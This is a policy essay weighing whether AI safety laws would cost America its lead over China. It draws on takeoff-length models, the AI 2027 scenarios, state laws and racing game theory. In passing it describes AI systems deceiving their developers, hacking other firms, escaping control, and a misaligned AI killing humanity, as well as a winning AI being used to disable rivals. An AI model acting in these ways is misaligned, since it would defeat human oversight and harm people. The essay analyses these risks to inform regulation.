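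Chip tracking could be worth more because it would help catch smugglers. If the ratios projected for 2026 lasted, ending smuggling would lengthen America's lead in computing power by about ten months, while the 1 per cent that Alexander allows for audits and tracking together would mean a loss of a few days. He puts the budget of the American agency responsible for catching smugglers at about $50 million a year, so chips that transmitted their location would save it a lot of work. But the state laws don't require tracking, and a location signal wouldn't show that a Chinese company was legally renting the chip in another country.

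The last benefit Alexander lists is that safety rules lower the chance of an accident that leads to much harsher rules. He compares the likely reaction to the response in aviation after the attacks of 2001, and thinks a 1 per cent cost would probably be worth it if it halved the chance of a catastrophe in the near future. Krishnan uses the same history to warn that rules keep growing once adopted. Both could be right, since a country might avoid a panicked crackdown and still see its modest rules expand every few years.

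Accidents can delay developers even when no new law follows, as the pauses of 2026 show. A two-week halt in training is a longer delay than losing 2 per cent of research computing power causes over a 36-month interval. The current laws may not prevent many such accidents, though. New York's definition of a critical safety incident generally requires death, injury or catastrophic damage, unless a model has deceived its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers but the incident didn't meet that definition, the 72-hour reporting requirement wouldn't apply, and regulators might learn of it only if the company chose to tell them.

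## If the interval lasts months

When the interval lasts only months, how much a delay from safety rules hurts the leading country can depend on whether the delay is longer than its lead. If the first country to reach superhuman AI gains a permanent advantage, a leader that is delayed by less than its lead still arrives first and loses almost nothing, but a slightly longer delay lets a rival arrive first and take the entire advantage.

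Suppose the interval lasts nine months, the shortest of the published medians, and the leader is six months ahead. Without any rule, the leader reaches superhuman AI in month 9 and the follower in month 15. A rule that delays the leader by one month leaves it five months ahead, while a seven-month delay puts it one month behind. Alexander estimates that the rules he considered would delay American companies by three to six days, so they could change the order of arrival only if the lead had shrunk to less than a week.

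Nobody will know the lead exactly, so the longest delay that would keep the leader in first place is also uncertain. If every lead between four and eight months is equally likely, the leader is certain to keep first place after a three-month delay, but has a 25 per cent chance of losing it after a five-month delay and a 75 per cent chance after a seven-month delay.

A leader can pause for longer and still reach superhuman AI first if the follower depends on copying it. In Gan's main case, the follower needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, and the leader may still finish first after that. If the leader pauses for 36 months while its chips accumulate, the follower passes it, then slows down because it has nobody left to copy. The leader then restarts and reaches superhuman AI in month 39.6, ahead of the follower. But the follower might be able to do serious damage with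 even a temporary lead, so Gan's analysis of agreements treats being overtaken as a loss in itself.

### How a fixed lag becomes a growing gap

A lead of six months doesn't stay the same size in capability, because progress along Gan's index speeds up towards the end of the interval. Solving his equation for the index at month t of an interval of T months gives:

capability = −log10(1 − 0.9 × (2^(t/12) − 1) / (2^(T/12) − 1))

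The powers of 2 come from growth in research capacity, and the 0.9 comes from the tenfold rise in research productivity. Suppose the follower copies nothing and goes through the same stages as the leader six months later, which it could do with half the leader's computing power. The table shows the gap between them as a percentage of the whole index.

| | 9-month interval | 18-month interval | 36-month interval |
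|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the interval | 14% | 6% | 2% |
| 12 months before the leader finishes | – | 10% | 10% |
| 6 months before | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| 3 months before | 34% | 32% | 29% |
| When the leader finishes | 88% | 71% | 60% |

In the 18-month case, the follower is at 29 per cent of the index when the leader finishes. The leader was at that point six months earlier and has since covered the other 71 per cent.

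A longer interval changes the final gap surprisingly little. Doubling it from 18 to 36 months reduces the gap only from 71 to 60 per cent, and by the same formula a ten-year interval would still end with a gap of 56 per cent. The final gap depends mostly on how much AI improves in the last six months. If research productivity stayed constant, the gap at the end of 18 months would be 45 per cent, and if the stock of chips also stopped growing, 33 per cent. A country with a three-year interval could therefore end with almost the same gap as one with 18 months, although it would have much longer to prepare.

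The next table shows the 18-month case with an added rule that delays the leader, assuming the leader makes up none of the lost time.

| Delay to the leader | First to arrive | Capability gap at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| None | Leader, by 6 months | 71% |
| 1 month | Leader, by 5 months | 65% |
| 3 months | Leader, by 3 months | 51% |
| 5 months | Leader, by 1 month | 25% |
| 7 months | Follower, by 1 month | 25% |

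Each month of delay does more damage as the lead runs out. The first month takes about 5 points off the leader's final gap, and the sixth takes off 25. The seventh takes off about as much as the sixth, so there is no sudden change in capability when the follower draws level. The outcome is all-or-nothing only if whoever arrives first gains something the second can't share.

### The argument for a single winner

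The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for such a prize in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He calls it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to prevail over all rivals. His main argument is that if rival projects are months apart and the takeoff lasts only days or weeks, the first project will finish its takeoff before the second begins, so a superintelligence will face opponents with roughly human-level AI.

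If the takeoff lasts months, two projects could go through it at once, which weakens the case for a single winner. Bostrom still thinks the frontrunner might win, because he expects progress to accelerate once AI does most of the work of improving itself. A head start of a few months would then become a large gap in capability, much as it does in Gan's model. The winner could use its AI to stop anyone else from building a competitor, leaving one dominant power in the world.

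*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a review that breaks Bostrom's argument into premises, lists the arrival of superintelligence and the decisive advantage separately. A country could have an AI that outthinks everyone and still lack the means to overpower everyone. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the rest of the world, according to *Superintelligence 6*, notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book.

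Alexander accepts the logic about timing but draws a different lesson from it. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, he compares nuclear weapons with stealth bombers. America's enemies had nothing like the atomic bomb when America built it, but they had only slightly worse planes when it built stealth bombers. He thinks AI resembles the bomb only if it improves itself explosively past some threshold. In that case, a country six months behind China could find overnight that China has fusion power and starships. Otherwise, a country two years behind would just have somewhat worse AI.

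He adds that an explosive takeoff is also when winning is least likely to help. A developer normally finds the faults in one model before it builds the next, and an AI that rewrites itself many times in a night leaves no time for that. People who dismiss the danger of losing control because they see AI as an ordinary technology therefore can't also claim that a few months' delay would be fatal. This is a good reply to politicians who hold both views, but it doesn't settle what happens in a nine-month takeoff, when there would be time for some testing but a six-month lead would still matter.

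*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that even a gradual takeoff could produce a single winner. Kokotajlo assumed that AI would develop like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with many competitors trading and stealing technology. He still put the chance that one project would win at 30 per cent or more. He later added a note saying the original argument "made a big mistake", so it gives little support to the idea that a lead of months is decisive when many rivals are close behind.

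### What a rival could do in six months

A follower six months behind will usually go through its own takeoff. A reader of Strange Loop Canon pointed out that a leader whose AI is a million times better may be only a few months ahead, and that the winner could be whoever improves fastest. Suppose superhuman AI is nine doublings of capability away. The leader doubles every two months and gets there in month 18. The follower starts six months later but doubles every month and a half, so it gets there in month 19.5. If both keep improving at these rates, the follower overtakes the leader in month 24.

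The leader in this example has six weeks to stop the follower from finishing. The same reader suggested that a company might get rich and buy up all the chips, but thought it would otherwise have to "play quite dirty", since news of a superintelligence would make other developers speed up. This supports Arbel and Tokson's point that a temporary lead lasts only if the winner uses it to disable its rivals.

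Gan's results depend heavily on this step. He starts from the AI Futures Project's judgement that a full-speed takeoff has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, defined as loss of control over AI. When two countries race, the chance rises to 80 per cent if the danger from both programmes ends when the first country finishes, for example because the winner intervenes against the other programme. It rises to 99 per cent if the follower continues until it finishes too. Gan describes the first case as an assumption, and he does not model how the winner would bring it about.

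Superhuman AI also takes time to turn into economic or military power. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report the sceptics' view that even the most brilliant ideas must pass through procurement and production before they change anything. If the leader needs a year to build the weapons its AI designs and the follower is six months behind, the follower will have had superhuman AI for six months when the weapons are ready. Spies could shorten the leader's advantage further.

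Some analysts fear that superhuman AI could overcome nuclear deterrence by locating an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countries could defeat such attempts with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall and colleagues don't think anyone can be confident about this, because people may understand a superintelligence's abilities about as poorly as gorillas understand those of humans.

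The delay between invention and use is a strong reason to doubt that a short lead would be decisive where power depends on factories, but hacking and persuasion need little more than the computers the AI already runs on. The leading country might use them to slow a rival's research for a few months, and that could be enough. So a short lead could still be decisive, but the usual account of an overnight victory leaves out several steps, each of which might take longer than the lead.

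### Attacks before the finish

A government that believed the first country to reach superhuman AI would win the competition might attack a rival before that rival succeeded. According to Rendall and colleagues, states have started preventive wars when they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. A country that was behind in AI could hack the leader's systems or bomb its data centres. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war.

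Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that this would happen. Superintelligence is still hypothetical, and officials may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might fail to stop a large AI programme. Since the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, it is hard to imagine either starting a war over research that looks harmless. The likelihood would rise if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. The United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might do so again to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

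A short interval makes an attack more tempting, because the follower has little time to catch up by other means, but it also makes an attack harder to organise. Within months, the follower would have to find out what models the leader was using internally, decide that they were dangerous and prepare a strike. Armies can't count AI capability the way they count missiles, so each side could misjudge who was ahead, and a government might attack because it wrongly believed it was about to lose.

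In a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster AI development could enhance strategic stability. One reason for hope is that AI advisers might be less prone than people to the misjudgements that start wars. That benefit would depend on leaders trusting the advice during a crisis, and they would have had only a few months to learn whether they should.

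The possibility of attack weakens the argument that a leader should drop safety rules to protect its lead. A larger lead makes the leader more likely to finish first, but it also gives the follower more reason to attack before that happens. Safety rules might reassure the follower if it could verify them, or they might give it more time to attack.

### Laws that take longer than the interval

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, nine months before it takes effect in January 2027. Illinois passed its law in July 2026, and the first audits it requires are due in 2028, at least 18 months after the governor signed it. These delays match the shortest and longest published medians for the interval, and they don't include the time spent writing and passing the laws. After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, California had no replacement in force until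 January 2026.

A legislature that waited for human-level AI before starting work on a law would probably finish too late. Only rules and powers already in place when the interval began could bind companies during it. OpenAI and Anthropic showed in 2026 that companies can stop some of their work within days, but they stopped voluntarily.

Some of the existing rules would also be in force but too slow. California requires a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. In Gan's 18-month case, the second half of the capability index takes about three months, so a company could file one summary at the halfway mark and the next after it had reached superhuman AI. A nine-month interval could begin and end between two of Illinois's annual audits. Incident reports are due within days or hours, so they would arrive in time to be useful, but none of the three state laws gives an official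 the power to halt a training run after reading one.

A legislature could deal with this in advance by tying duties to capabilities instead of dates. For example, it could require an outside test before a company uses a model that can do most of its own research, or authorise a regulator to order a halt under stated conditions. The "kill switch" under discussion in Congress might be a power of this kind. Such a law would cost companies very little until they reached the threshold.

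Legislators would have to write the rules without knowing facts they will need, such as how productive safety research will be. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan studies a regulator in this position that promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and the total delay within a deadline. In his scenario, safety research must make the final model about 57 times less dangerous, which takes at least 17.2 months even if the company uses all its chips for safety. The regulator has 30 months, which is the 18-month interval plus the 12 months of delay it thinks the country can tolerate. It can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes.

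A nine-month interval plus only six months of tolerable delay would give the regulator 15 months. If the safety research still took 17.2 months, the regulator would have to break one of its promises, even if the research was as productive as Gan assumes. Nobody has measured this productivity, so his figures illustrate the problem without showing how likely it is. A regulator could learn from the first year of a long interval and adjust the rule, but in a short one it would be stuck with its first guess. A badly designed gate could then use up the lead before anyone repealed it.

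### The two endings of AI 2027

In AI 2027, a scenario by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, the American company OpenBrain faces this choice with a lead of a few months over its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Signs have appeared that OpenBrain's most capable model, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the racing ending first, then added a more hopeful one that starts from roughly the same premises.

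In the racing ending, the Americans press on because China is close behind. According to TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario could superintelligence arrive by 2027 and what happens next* (2025), the AI then directs a rapid build-up of robot factories, modelled on American bomber production in the Second World War, which went from nothing to one aircraft an hour in three years. Once there are enough robots, the AI kills everyone with a biological weapon. The United States keeps its lead over China to the end but gains nothing from it.

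The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* recounts the slowdown ending, in which OpenBrain discovers that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. The government pools the country's computing power and puts outside overseers into the company. Outside researchers join the safety work, and OpenBrain switches to models whose written reasoning people can read, so the researchers can notice misalignment as it develops. The superintelligence they eventually build answers to a committee of company leaders and officials. The United States uses part of its lead for safety work and still has enough left. The paper doesn't present this as a wholly happy result, since a small group that controls a superintelligence could use it to seize power.

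The two endings illustrate the choice but can't show which option is better, because the authors decided how each would turn out. If they had made Agent-4 harmless, racing would have turned out fine. If they had put DeepCent a week behind, the slowdown might have let China win the race. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* likewise explains that a frontrunner with a large enough lead can adopt safety measures that slow it down and still stay ahead, but one in a tight race may be unable to slow down without losing its lead.

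The slowdown ending also pools the country's chips, which gives OpenBrain more computing power and lets it make up some of the time it loses to the delay. In the real United States, this would mean taking chips from competing companies within weeks, and the government would need to already have the legal power to do so.

The timing of a stop matters as much as its length. Gan's scenario places three quarters of the total risk in the second half of the capability index, which covers the last three months of an 18-month interval. In those same months, a follower six months behind loses the most ground, as the gap grows from 32 to 71 per cent of the index. A leader that stopped for a month just before the end would give up more capability than at any other time, just as its models were becoming most dangerous. The three-quarters figure is Gan's assumption, but AI 2027 puts the decision on whether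 to stop at a similar point, after the warning signs appear and before the AI is superintelligent.

In a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, the choice is harder because OpenBrain has two strong American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only one month behind. If OpenBrain stopped alone for two months, both would pass it. An American law could make all three companies stop together, which would remove the domestic race. How long they could stop without being overtaken would then depend only on their lead over DeepCent. The law would have to be in force before the first of them reached human-level AI.

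## If the interval lasts years or decades

If AI takes ten years to go from human-level to superhuman and improves at a steady pace, a follower six months behind has covered 95 per cent of the distance when the leader finishes. It reaches each level only six months after the leader does, so no single month decides the competition. A safety rule that delays the leader by three months leaves its firms and armed forces with slightly older models for a while. A country's gains from AI then depend more on how widely it uses the models, and on its chips, electricity and skilled workers, than on a lead of a few months.

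A long interval doesn't guarantee that the two countries stay this close. If AI speeds up its own development, most of the progress may come at the end. By Gan's equation, the follower would be behind by 56 per cent of the capability index even at the end of a ten-year interval. The last year would then look much like a short interval, except that both countries would have had nine years to prepare for it.

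### Who won the race for electricity?

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Alexander argues that if AI is like electricity, cars or computers, a country that falls behind can copy the leader and catch up, although being behind might decide the outcome of a war fought before it caught up. Thomas Edison got rich, but his success gave America no special advantage, and every developed country now has electricity. Karl Benz and Henry Ford founded companies that still matter, but Toyota and Tesla matter just as much. Computers came from a long series of small advances, and the centre of chip-making is now in Taiwan.

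His examples show that inventing something first is a poor predictor of who gains from it later, but not that the spread of a technology leaves national power unchanged. Klaassen and McDonald (2026) argue in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* that the United States dominated the twentieth century because it combined scientific breakthroughs with manufacturing at home. They cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that wide use of a technology usually brings greater returns than small improvements in its performance. A country could therefore keep the best models throughout a long interval and still lose power relative to its rivals.

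Suppose AI raises the output of each firm that uses it by 12 per cent in the leading country and by 10 per cent in the follower, whose models are older. If firms producing 40 per cent of the leader's output use AI, its economy gains 4.8 per cent. If the follower's share is 60 per cent, its economy gains 6 per cent. If the benefit to each firm grows by a quarter every year, a rule that delays the leader's new models by six days costs it about 0.02 per cent of output. A rule that stops one in ten of its AI-using firms from using AI costs 0.48 per cent, about 24 times as much. These figures are invented, but they show that a rule on users can do more damage than a short delay to the models even if it deters few of them, since losing one user in 240 would cost about as much as the six-day delay.

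### From a few developers to thousands of users

The safety laws in California, New York and Illinois put their main duties on a handful of companies, whereas Colorado's AI Act of 2024 applied mostly to organisations that use AI. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an organisation with a "high-risk" system had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. To be legally presumed to have done so, it needed a risk-management programme, an impact assessment and a yearly review of each system. It also had to notify people when AI was a substantial factor in an important decision about them, let them correct their data and offer them an appeal, with a human reviewer where feasible. If it discovered discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general.

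The important decisions included those about jobs, housing, medical care and financial services. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined a "substantial factor" to include any prediction or recommendation about a person that served as a basis for the decision, so the law would probably have covered an employer that asked a chatbot to rank job applicants. Alexander slightly overstates the law's reach by describing it as covering any institution that uses AI to make decisions. Insurers and many banks could comply by following other rules, and National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) indicates that the original law had an exemption for small businesses.

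The total cost of such a law depends on how many organisations it covers. If five large developers each spent $25 million a year on safety tests, which is Alexander's figure, the total would be $125 million a year. If an impact assessment cost only $5,000 but 100,000 organisations had to complete one every year, the total would be $500 million a year. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander worries even more about effects that don't appear in a budget. Some users might decide not to adopt AI, some startups might fail early, and a big company with good lawyers might dominate a market because customers were afraid to try anyone else. More computing power wouldn't necessarily make up for these losses.

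### Colorado repeals its law before it starts

Colorado's original AI law never took effect. AI companies objected to it soon after it passed, and Governor Jared Polis, who had signed it, also had doubts, according to Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado’s Repeal And Replacement*. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it with a narrower law, which Polis signed on 14 May, less than two weeks after its introduction. The state's House passed the replacement by 57 votes to 6, compared with 41 to 22 for the original. In CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), the replacement's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, called the first version "pretty aggressive".

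Colorado's new AI law drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programme, the annual impact assessment and the duty to report discrimination, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). From January 2027, an organisation must notify people before it uses an automated tool that materially influences an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to explain what part the tool played, and the person can ask for a human review. The organisation must keep records for three years. Developers must describe their tools' intended uses, limits and training data to the organisations that use them.

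Some of these duties may cost more than the ones they replaced. Before, a company could do one impact assessment a year for a hiring system, but now it may have to explain every rejection separately. The law also drops the exemption for small businesses, and each violation can cost up to $20,000. But according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), until 2030 the attorney general must usually give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

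Enforcement may start well after the law takes effect, but nobody knows when. Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued over the original law in April 2026, and the US Justice Department sought to join the case on its side. Under a court order, the attorney general can't enforce either version until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to block the law. The state adopted the detailed rules in November, which gives xAI 28 days to make that request, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026).

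### Has regulation slowed adoption?

There is little direct evidence on whether rules like Colorado's slow the spread of AI. The original law provides none because no organisation ever had to comply with it, although some spent money preparing. The state hasn't published an estimate of what the replacement will cost businesses, as Crenshaw (2026) complains on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. The Chamber wants businesses to have at least another year to comply, so it has an interest in presenting the cost as high or unknown, but an estimate would be useful to both sides.

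Europe's AI Act also regulates important uses of AI, but its duties for high-risk uses haven't begun, so the cost of complying with them can't explain how much AI European firms use today. EU bodies agreed in May 2026 to delay parts of the act, and these duties now begin in December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). European firms may still have held back because they expected the duties.

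Klaassen and McDonald report that 40 per cent of firms in the United States and Europe have built AI into their work, but they don't give separate figures that would show whether Europe is behind. They also cite an MIT report in which 95 per cent of American AI projects had no measurable effect on profit or loss. The United States has no national equivalent of Europe's AI Act, so regulation can't be the only obstacle. Klaassen and McDonald's explanation is that Western firms mostly use AI in offices, where it is harder to automate a process from start to finish than in a factory.

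Klaassen and McDonald also think safety rules could speed up adoption by making people trust AI. In a 2025 survey they cite, 72 per cent of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32 per cent in the United States and other Western democracies. They recommend independent testing and more public say in how organisations use AI. Distrust could well slow adoption, but the survey doesn't show that testing would reduce distrust. Klaassen and McDonald attribute much of China's trust to decades in which technology visibly improved people's lives.

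The evidence therefore doesn't support a confident claim in either direction. It would help to compare similar firms on either side of a legal threshold, before and after the duties began. Colorado could have provided such a comparison if it had kept the original law and its small-business exemption, and Europe may provide one after 2027.

### China's plan to follow fast

In Alexander's account, China's strategy of deploying weaker models sooner suits a long interval. China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chipmaking. Until then, it hopes to use smuggled chips and stolen technology to keep its models only one or two years behind America's instead of four or five. Alexander based this mostly on private conversations, so it is an informed interpretation of Chinese policy rather than a published plan.

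Klaassen and McDonald's figures fit this account. China uses more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined. It has 18 fully automated port terminals and is building 27 more, and 260 hospitals use DeepSeek's models. It generated over 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, more than the United States, the European Union and India together. About 105 million people work in Chinese manufacturing, compared with 13 million in the United States.

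These figures exaggerate China's lead in using AI. A welding robot or an automated crane may not use a general AI model. China also has about four times as many people as the United States, so its eightfold lead in manufacturing workers is only about twofold per person. Its electricity and factories are advantages, but they would matter most once China had enough chips to use them for AI.

Krishnan doubts that China is content to follow. In Strange Loop Canon, he points out that China already leads in electric cars, solar panels and 5G, and that its government doesn't always reveal what it is concentrating on. The companies that led those industries began by learning from foreign firms, so a country can follow fast and then overtake. If the interval lasts ten years, China may have enough time to do the same in AI.

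### Do Chinese leaders expect superintelligence?

Alexander infers from this strategy that the Chinese "don't really believe" in superintelligence or in AI that repeatedly improves itself. If they did, he argues, they wouldn't be so relaxed about letting America stay a year or two ahead. He makes an exception for Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, but thinks Chinese company bosses have less influence over their government than American bosses have over theirs. The Chinese bosses also have less money, so they would need the state's support for a building programme on the American scale.

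Official reactions in September 2026 gave this view some support. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that after Amodei called for a slowdown, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman condemned "fearmongering", and the state newspaper China Daily called the American proposals a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance. It also reports that policymakers in Beijing generally see AI as powerful but governable. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, describes the Americans as running sprints and the Chinese as running a marathon, and says Beijing has no intention of letting Americans' fear of their own models slow it down.

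But the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which Beijing published that same month, is hard to reconcile with Alexander's claim. In its preface, TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, writes that AI already shows a self-accelerating tendency to improve itself recursively. The committee calls for vigilance over whether the technology's speed and direction will go beyond what people can predict and control. It worked under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, so the passage carries more official weight than one scientist's opinion. At least one senior official is also worried about America's lead. China's minister of state security warned that month that advanced American models could threaten the country's critical infrastructure.

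Officials can worry about losing control of AI without expecting superintelligence soon or thinking that the first country to build it will win. TC260 also makes innovation the first priority. It now seems wrong to say that Chinese leaders dismiss self-improving AI, but there is still no clear sign that they are organising the country around reaching superintelligence first. A large state programme to pool chips for one developer would be much stronger evidence of this than any preface. Krishnan warns that the Chinese government could change course quickly. That warning applies especially to a long interval, because American progress would keep giving the government reasons to do so for years.

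### China's own safety rules

A safety rule reduces America's lead only if it delays American companies more than Chinese ones, and China also regulates AI. In May 2026, three Chinese government bodies issued a policy on AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The policy requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Under the policy, users should keep the final say over decisions. China is also drafting a mandatory national safety standard for agents, which Brian Tse of the research group Concordia AI says would be the first in the world.

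Until recently, Chinese companies published very little about safety. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, in which only 3.6 per cent came with a safety report from the developer. By December, Tencent had published an 81-page report that included independent tests, DeepSeek had paid an outside group to examine whether one of its models could escape human control, and Moonshot AI had reduced the hacking abilities of its latest model. Officials had also announced plans for a law covering AI from development to use.

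It isn't clear how much these rules slow Chinese developers. The requirements for agents may slow factories and offices as well as AI companies, since keeping a person in charge of final decisions takes time wherever people use the systems. China could then lose some speed in the application layer, where it hopes to win. But the effect depends on how strictly officials enforce the rules, and a government that puts innovation first may enforce them lightly.

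### What ten years do to a rule

Over a long interval, a safety rule can delay a country more each year because legislators keep adding to it. Suppose safety rules slow AI research by 1 per cent in the first year, 2 per cent in the second and so on up to 10 per cent in the tenth. By the end, the country has lost 6.6 months of progress, about as much as the American lead. If the slowdown had stayed at 1 per cent, the loss would have been 1.2 months. If legislators had cut it back to 1 per cent after five years and it had then risen again at the same rate, the loss would have been 3.6 months.

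Growing computing power could make up for much of this. If it doubled every six months, as in Gan's scenario, research capacity would double every year, and even a constant 10 per cent slowdown of all research would delay superhuman AI by only 1.8 months over a ten-year interval. But companies would need about a million times as much computing power at the end of the interval as at the start, and it is hard to see how they could get it. Accumulating rules are therefore a greater danger in a long interval than Gan's formula suggests.

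Krishnan thinks rules mostly accumulate, but Colorado removed the heaviest parts of its law before they applied to anyone. Officials also revised the detailed rules for the replacement law after receiving more than sixty comments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). The same day Polis signed the replacement, he also signed a law requiring state agencies to review their rules every five years. One state doesn't disprove Krishnan's point, especially as Colorado acted under pressure from businesses and the federal government. Still, Colorado took two years to pass a law, find it too broad and replace it, which is a fifth of a ten-year interval but more than twice as long as a nine-month one.

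More time also lets governments copy each other's rules. Colorado based its original AI law on the EU's approach, and California later adopted regulations on automated decisions, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing And Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Colorado copied the EU's approach before anyone knew how well it would work, so copying can spread mistakes as well as good ideas. Rapley writes that China offers its own framework to trading partners that adopt Chinese AI. If rivals end up with similar rules and enforce them equally, those rules no longer put either country at a disadvantage.

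A long interval may affect the competition most by giving China time to catch up on computing power, regardless of safety rules. Alexander expects China to be able to compete seriously by about 2035, and then probably to overtake America because it can build factories and power stations faster. He also expects Chinese chips to be much cheaper, since Nvidia keeps about 90 per cent of the price of each advanced chip as profit. Nvidia would probably cut its prices if it faced serious competition, so that advantage may be smaller than he thinks.

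If human-level AI arrived at the end of 2028, a nine-month interval would end in 2029, while America still had far more chips than China. A ten-year interval would end in 2038, three years after Alexander expects China to become competitive. America could lose its lead in that time even if it adopted no safety rules. A three-month delay would be more dangerous in 2036 than in 2029, because America might no longer have a lead.

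### Krishnan's decision tree

Krishnan's decision tree in Strange Loop Canon combines these possibilities. The first question is whether AI will improve itself. If so, he assumes that the first country to reach superintelligence wins permanently, and the next question is whether China is close behind. If not, AI improves gradually, and the next question is whether models or applications decide the competition. The tree has eight endings, and the last column of the table compares each with Alexander's conclusion that safety rules won't make America lose the race.

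| Does AI improve itself? | What else is true | What Krishnan expects | Does Alexander's conclusion hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | China is close, and rules slow developers appreciably | Disaster | No |
| Yes | China is close, but rules add little delay | The burden doesn't matter | Yes |
| Yes | America has a durable lead, and model quality matters most | There is time for safety work | Yes |
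| Yes | America has a durable lead, and wide use matters most | Rules might not matter | Probably |
| No | Models decide, and America keeps its chip advantage | Rules are almost free | Yes |
| No | Models decide, and China can catch up | Rules are a small but real drag | Yes, unless the race is very close |
| No | Applications decide, and rules slow their use | Lawyers and paperwork get in the way everywhere | No |
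| No | Applications decide, and rules affect only models | No problem | Yes |

Krishnan says Alexander's argument works in only a few parts of the tree, but it clearly fails in only two of the eight endings. The endings aren't equally probable, so the other six don't make it 75 per cent likely to be right. Krishnan objects that Alexander needs several things to be true at once, for example that China will keep doubting superintelligence and that the costs nobody can measure are small.

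The first failure would happen only if rules slowed developers by months while China was only months behind. Alexander's figures imply a delay of three to six days, which is far too short, but a strict gate on new models could cause a long enough delay.

The second failure happens only if safety rules slow the use of AI across the economy. Krishnan thinks Colorado has shown that rules on models affect applications, but Colorado regulated applications directly, and its aim was to prevent discrimination, not catastrophes. The lawsuit that xAI filed after Krishnan wrote is better evidence of a connection, because xAI builds general models and was worried enough about a law on their uses to go to court. Models and applications are harder to regulate separately than Alexander suggests, although this example shows a rule on applications affecting a model developer, not a rule on models affecting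 applications.

The answers in the tree are also fixed, but a country could move from one ending to another during a long interval. America might begin with a chip advantage so large that safety rules barely set it back. If China caught up by the late 2030s, the same rules could slow America down in the competition. Legislators would need to review the rules as the lead changed, even if the rules had worked well.

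Krishnan doesn't put much weight on AI improving itself without people, so he considers gradual progress more likely. His main worry in that case is that America could become "the Brussels of AI", a place known more for regulating the technology than for using it. He concedes that most rules proposed at the time didn't seem to have that effect.

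## What game theory says about racing and rules

Krishnan's tree treats each country's behaviour as fixed, but how much safety a country can adopt without falling too far behind depends on what its rival does, and the rival faces the same problem. Game theory studies such choices, usually by looking for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could gain by changing only its own. In most formal models of AI racing, competition can push developers into more risk than they would choose together. The models differ on when a rule would help, partly because they treat the length of the race differently.

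### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is given a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures "enmity". At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

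Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e / μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the lower safety costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so:

s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

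When μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. The table gives the chance of disaster for μ = 1, including cases where teams know more about each other.

| | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
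| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
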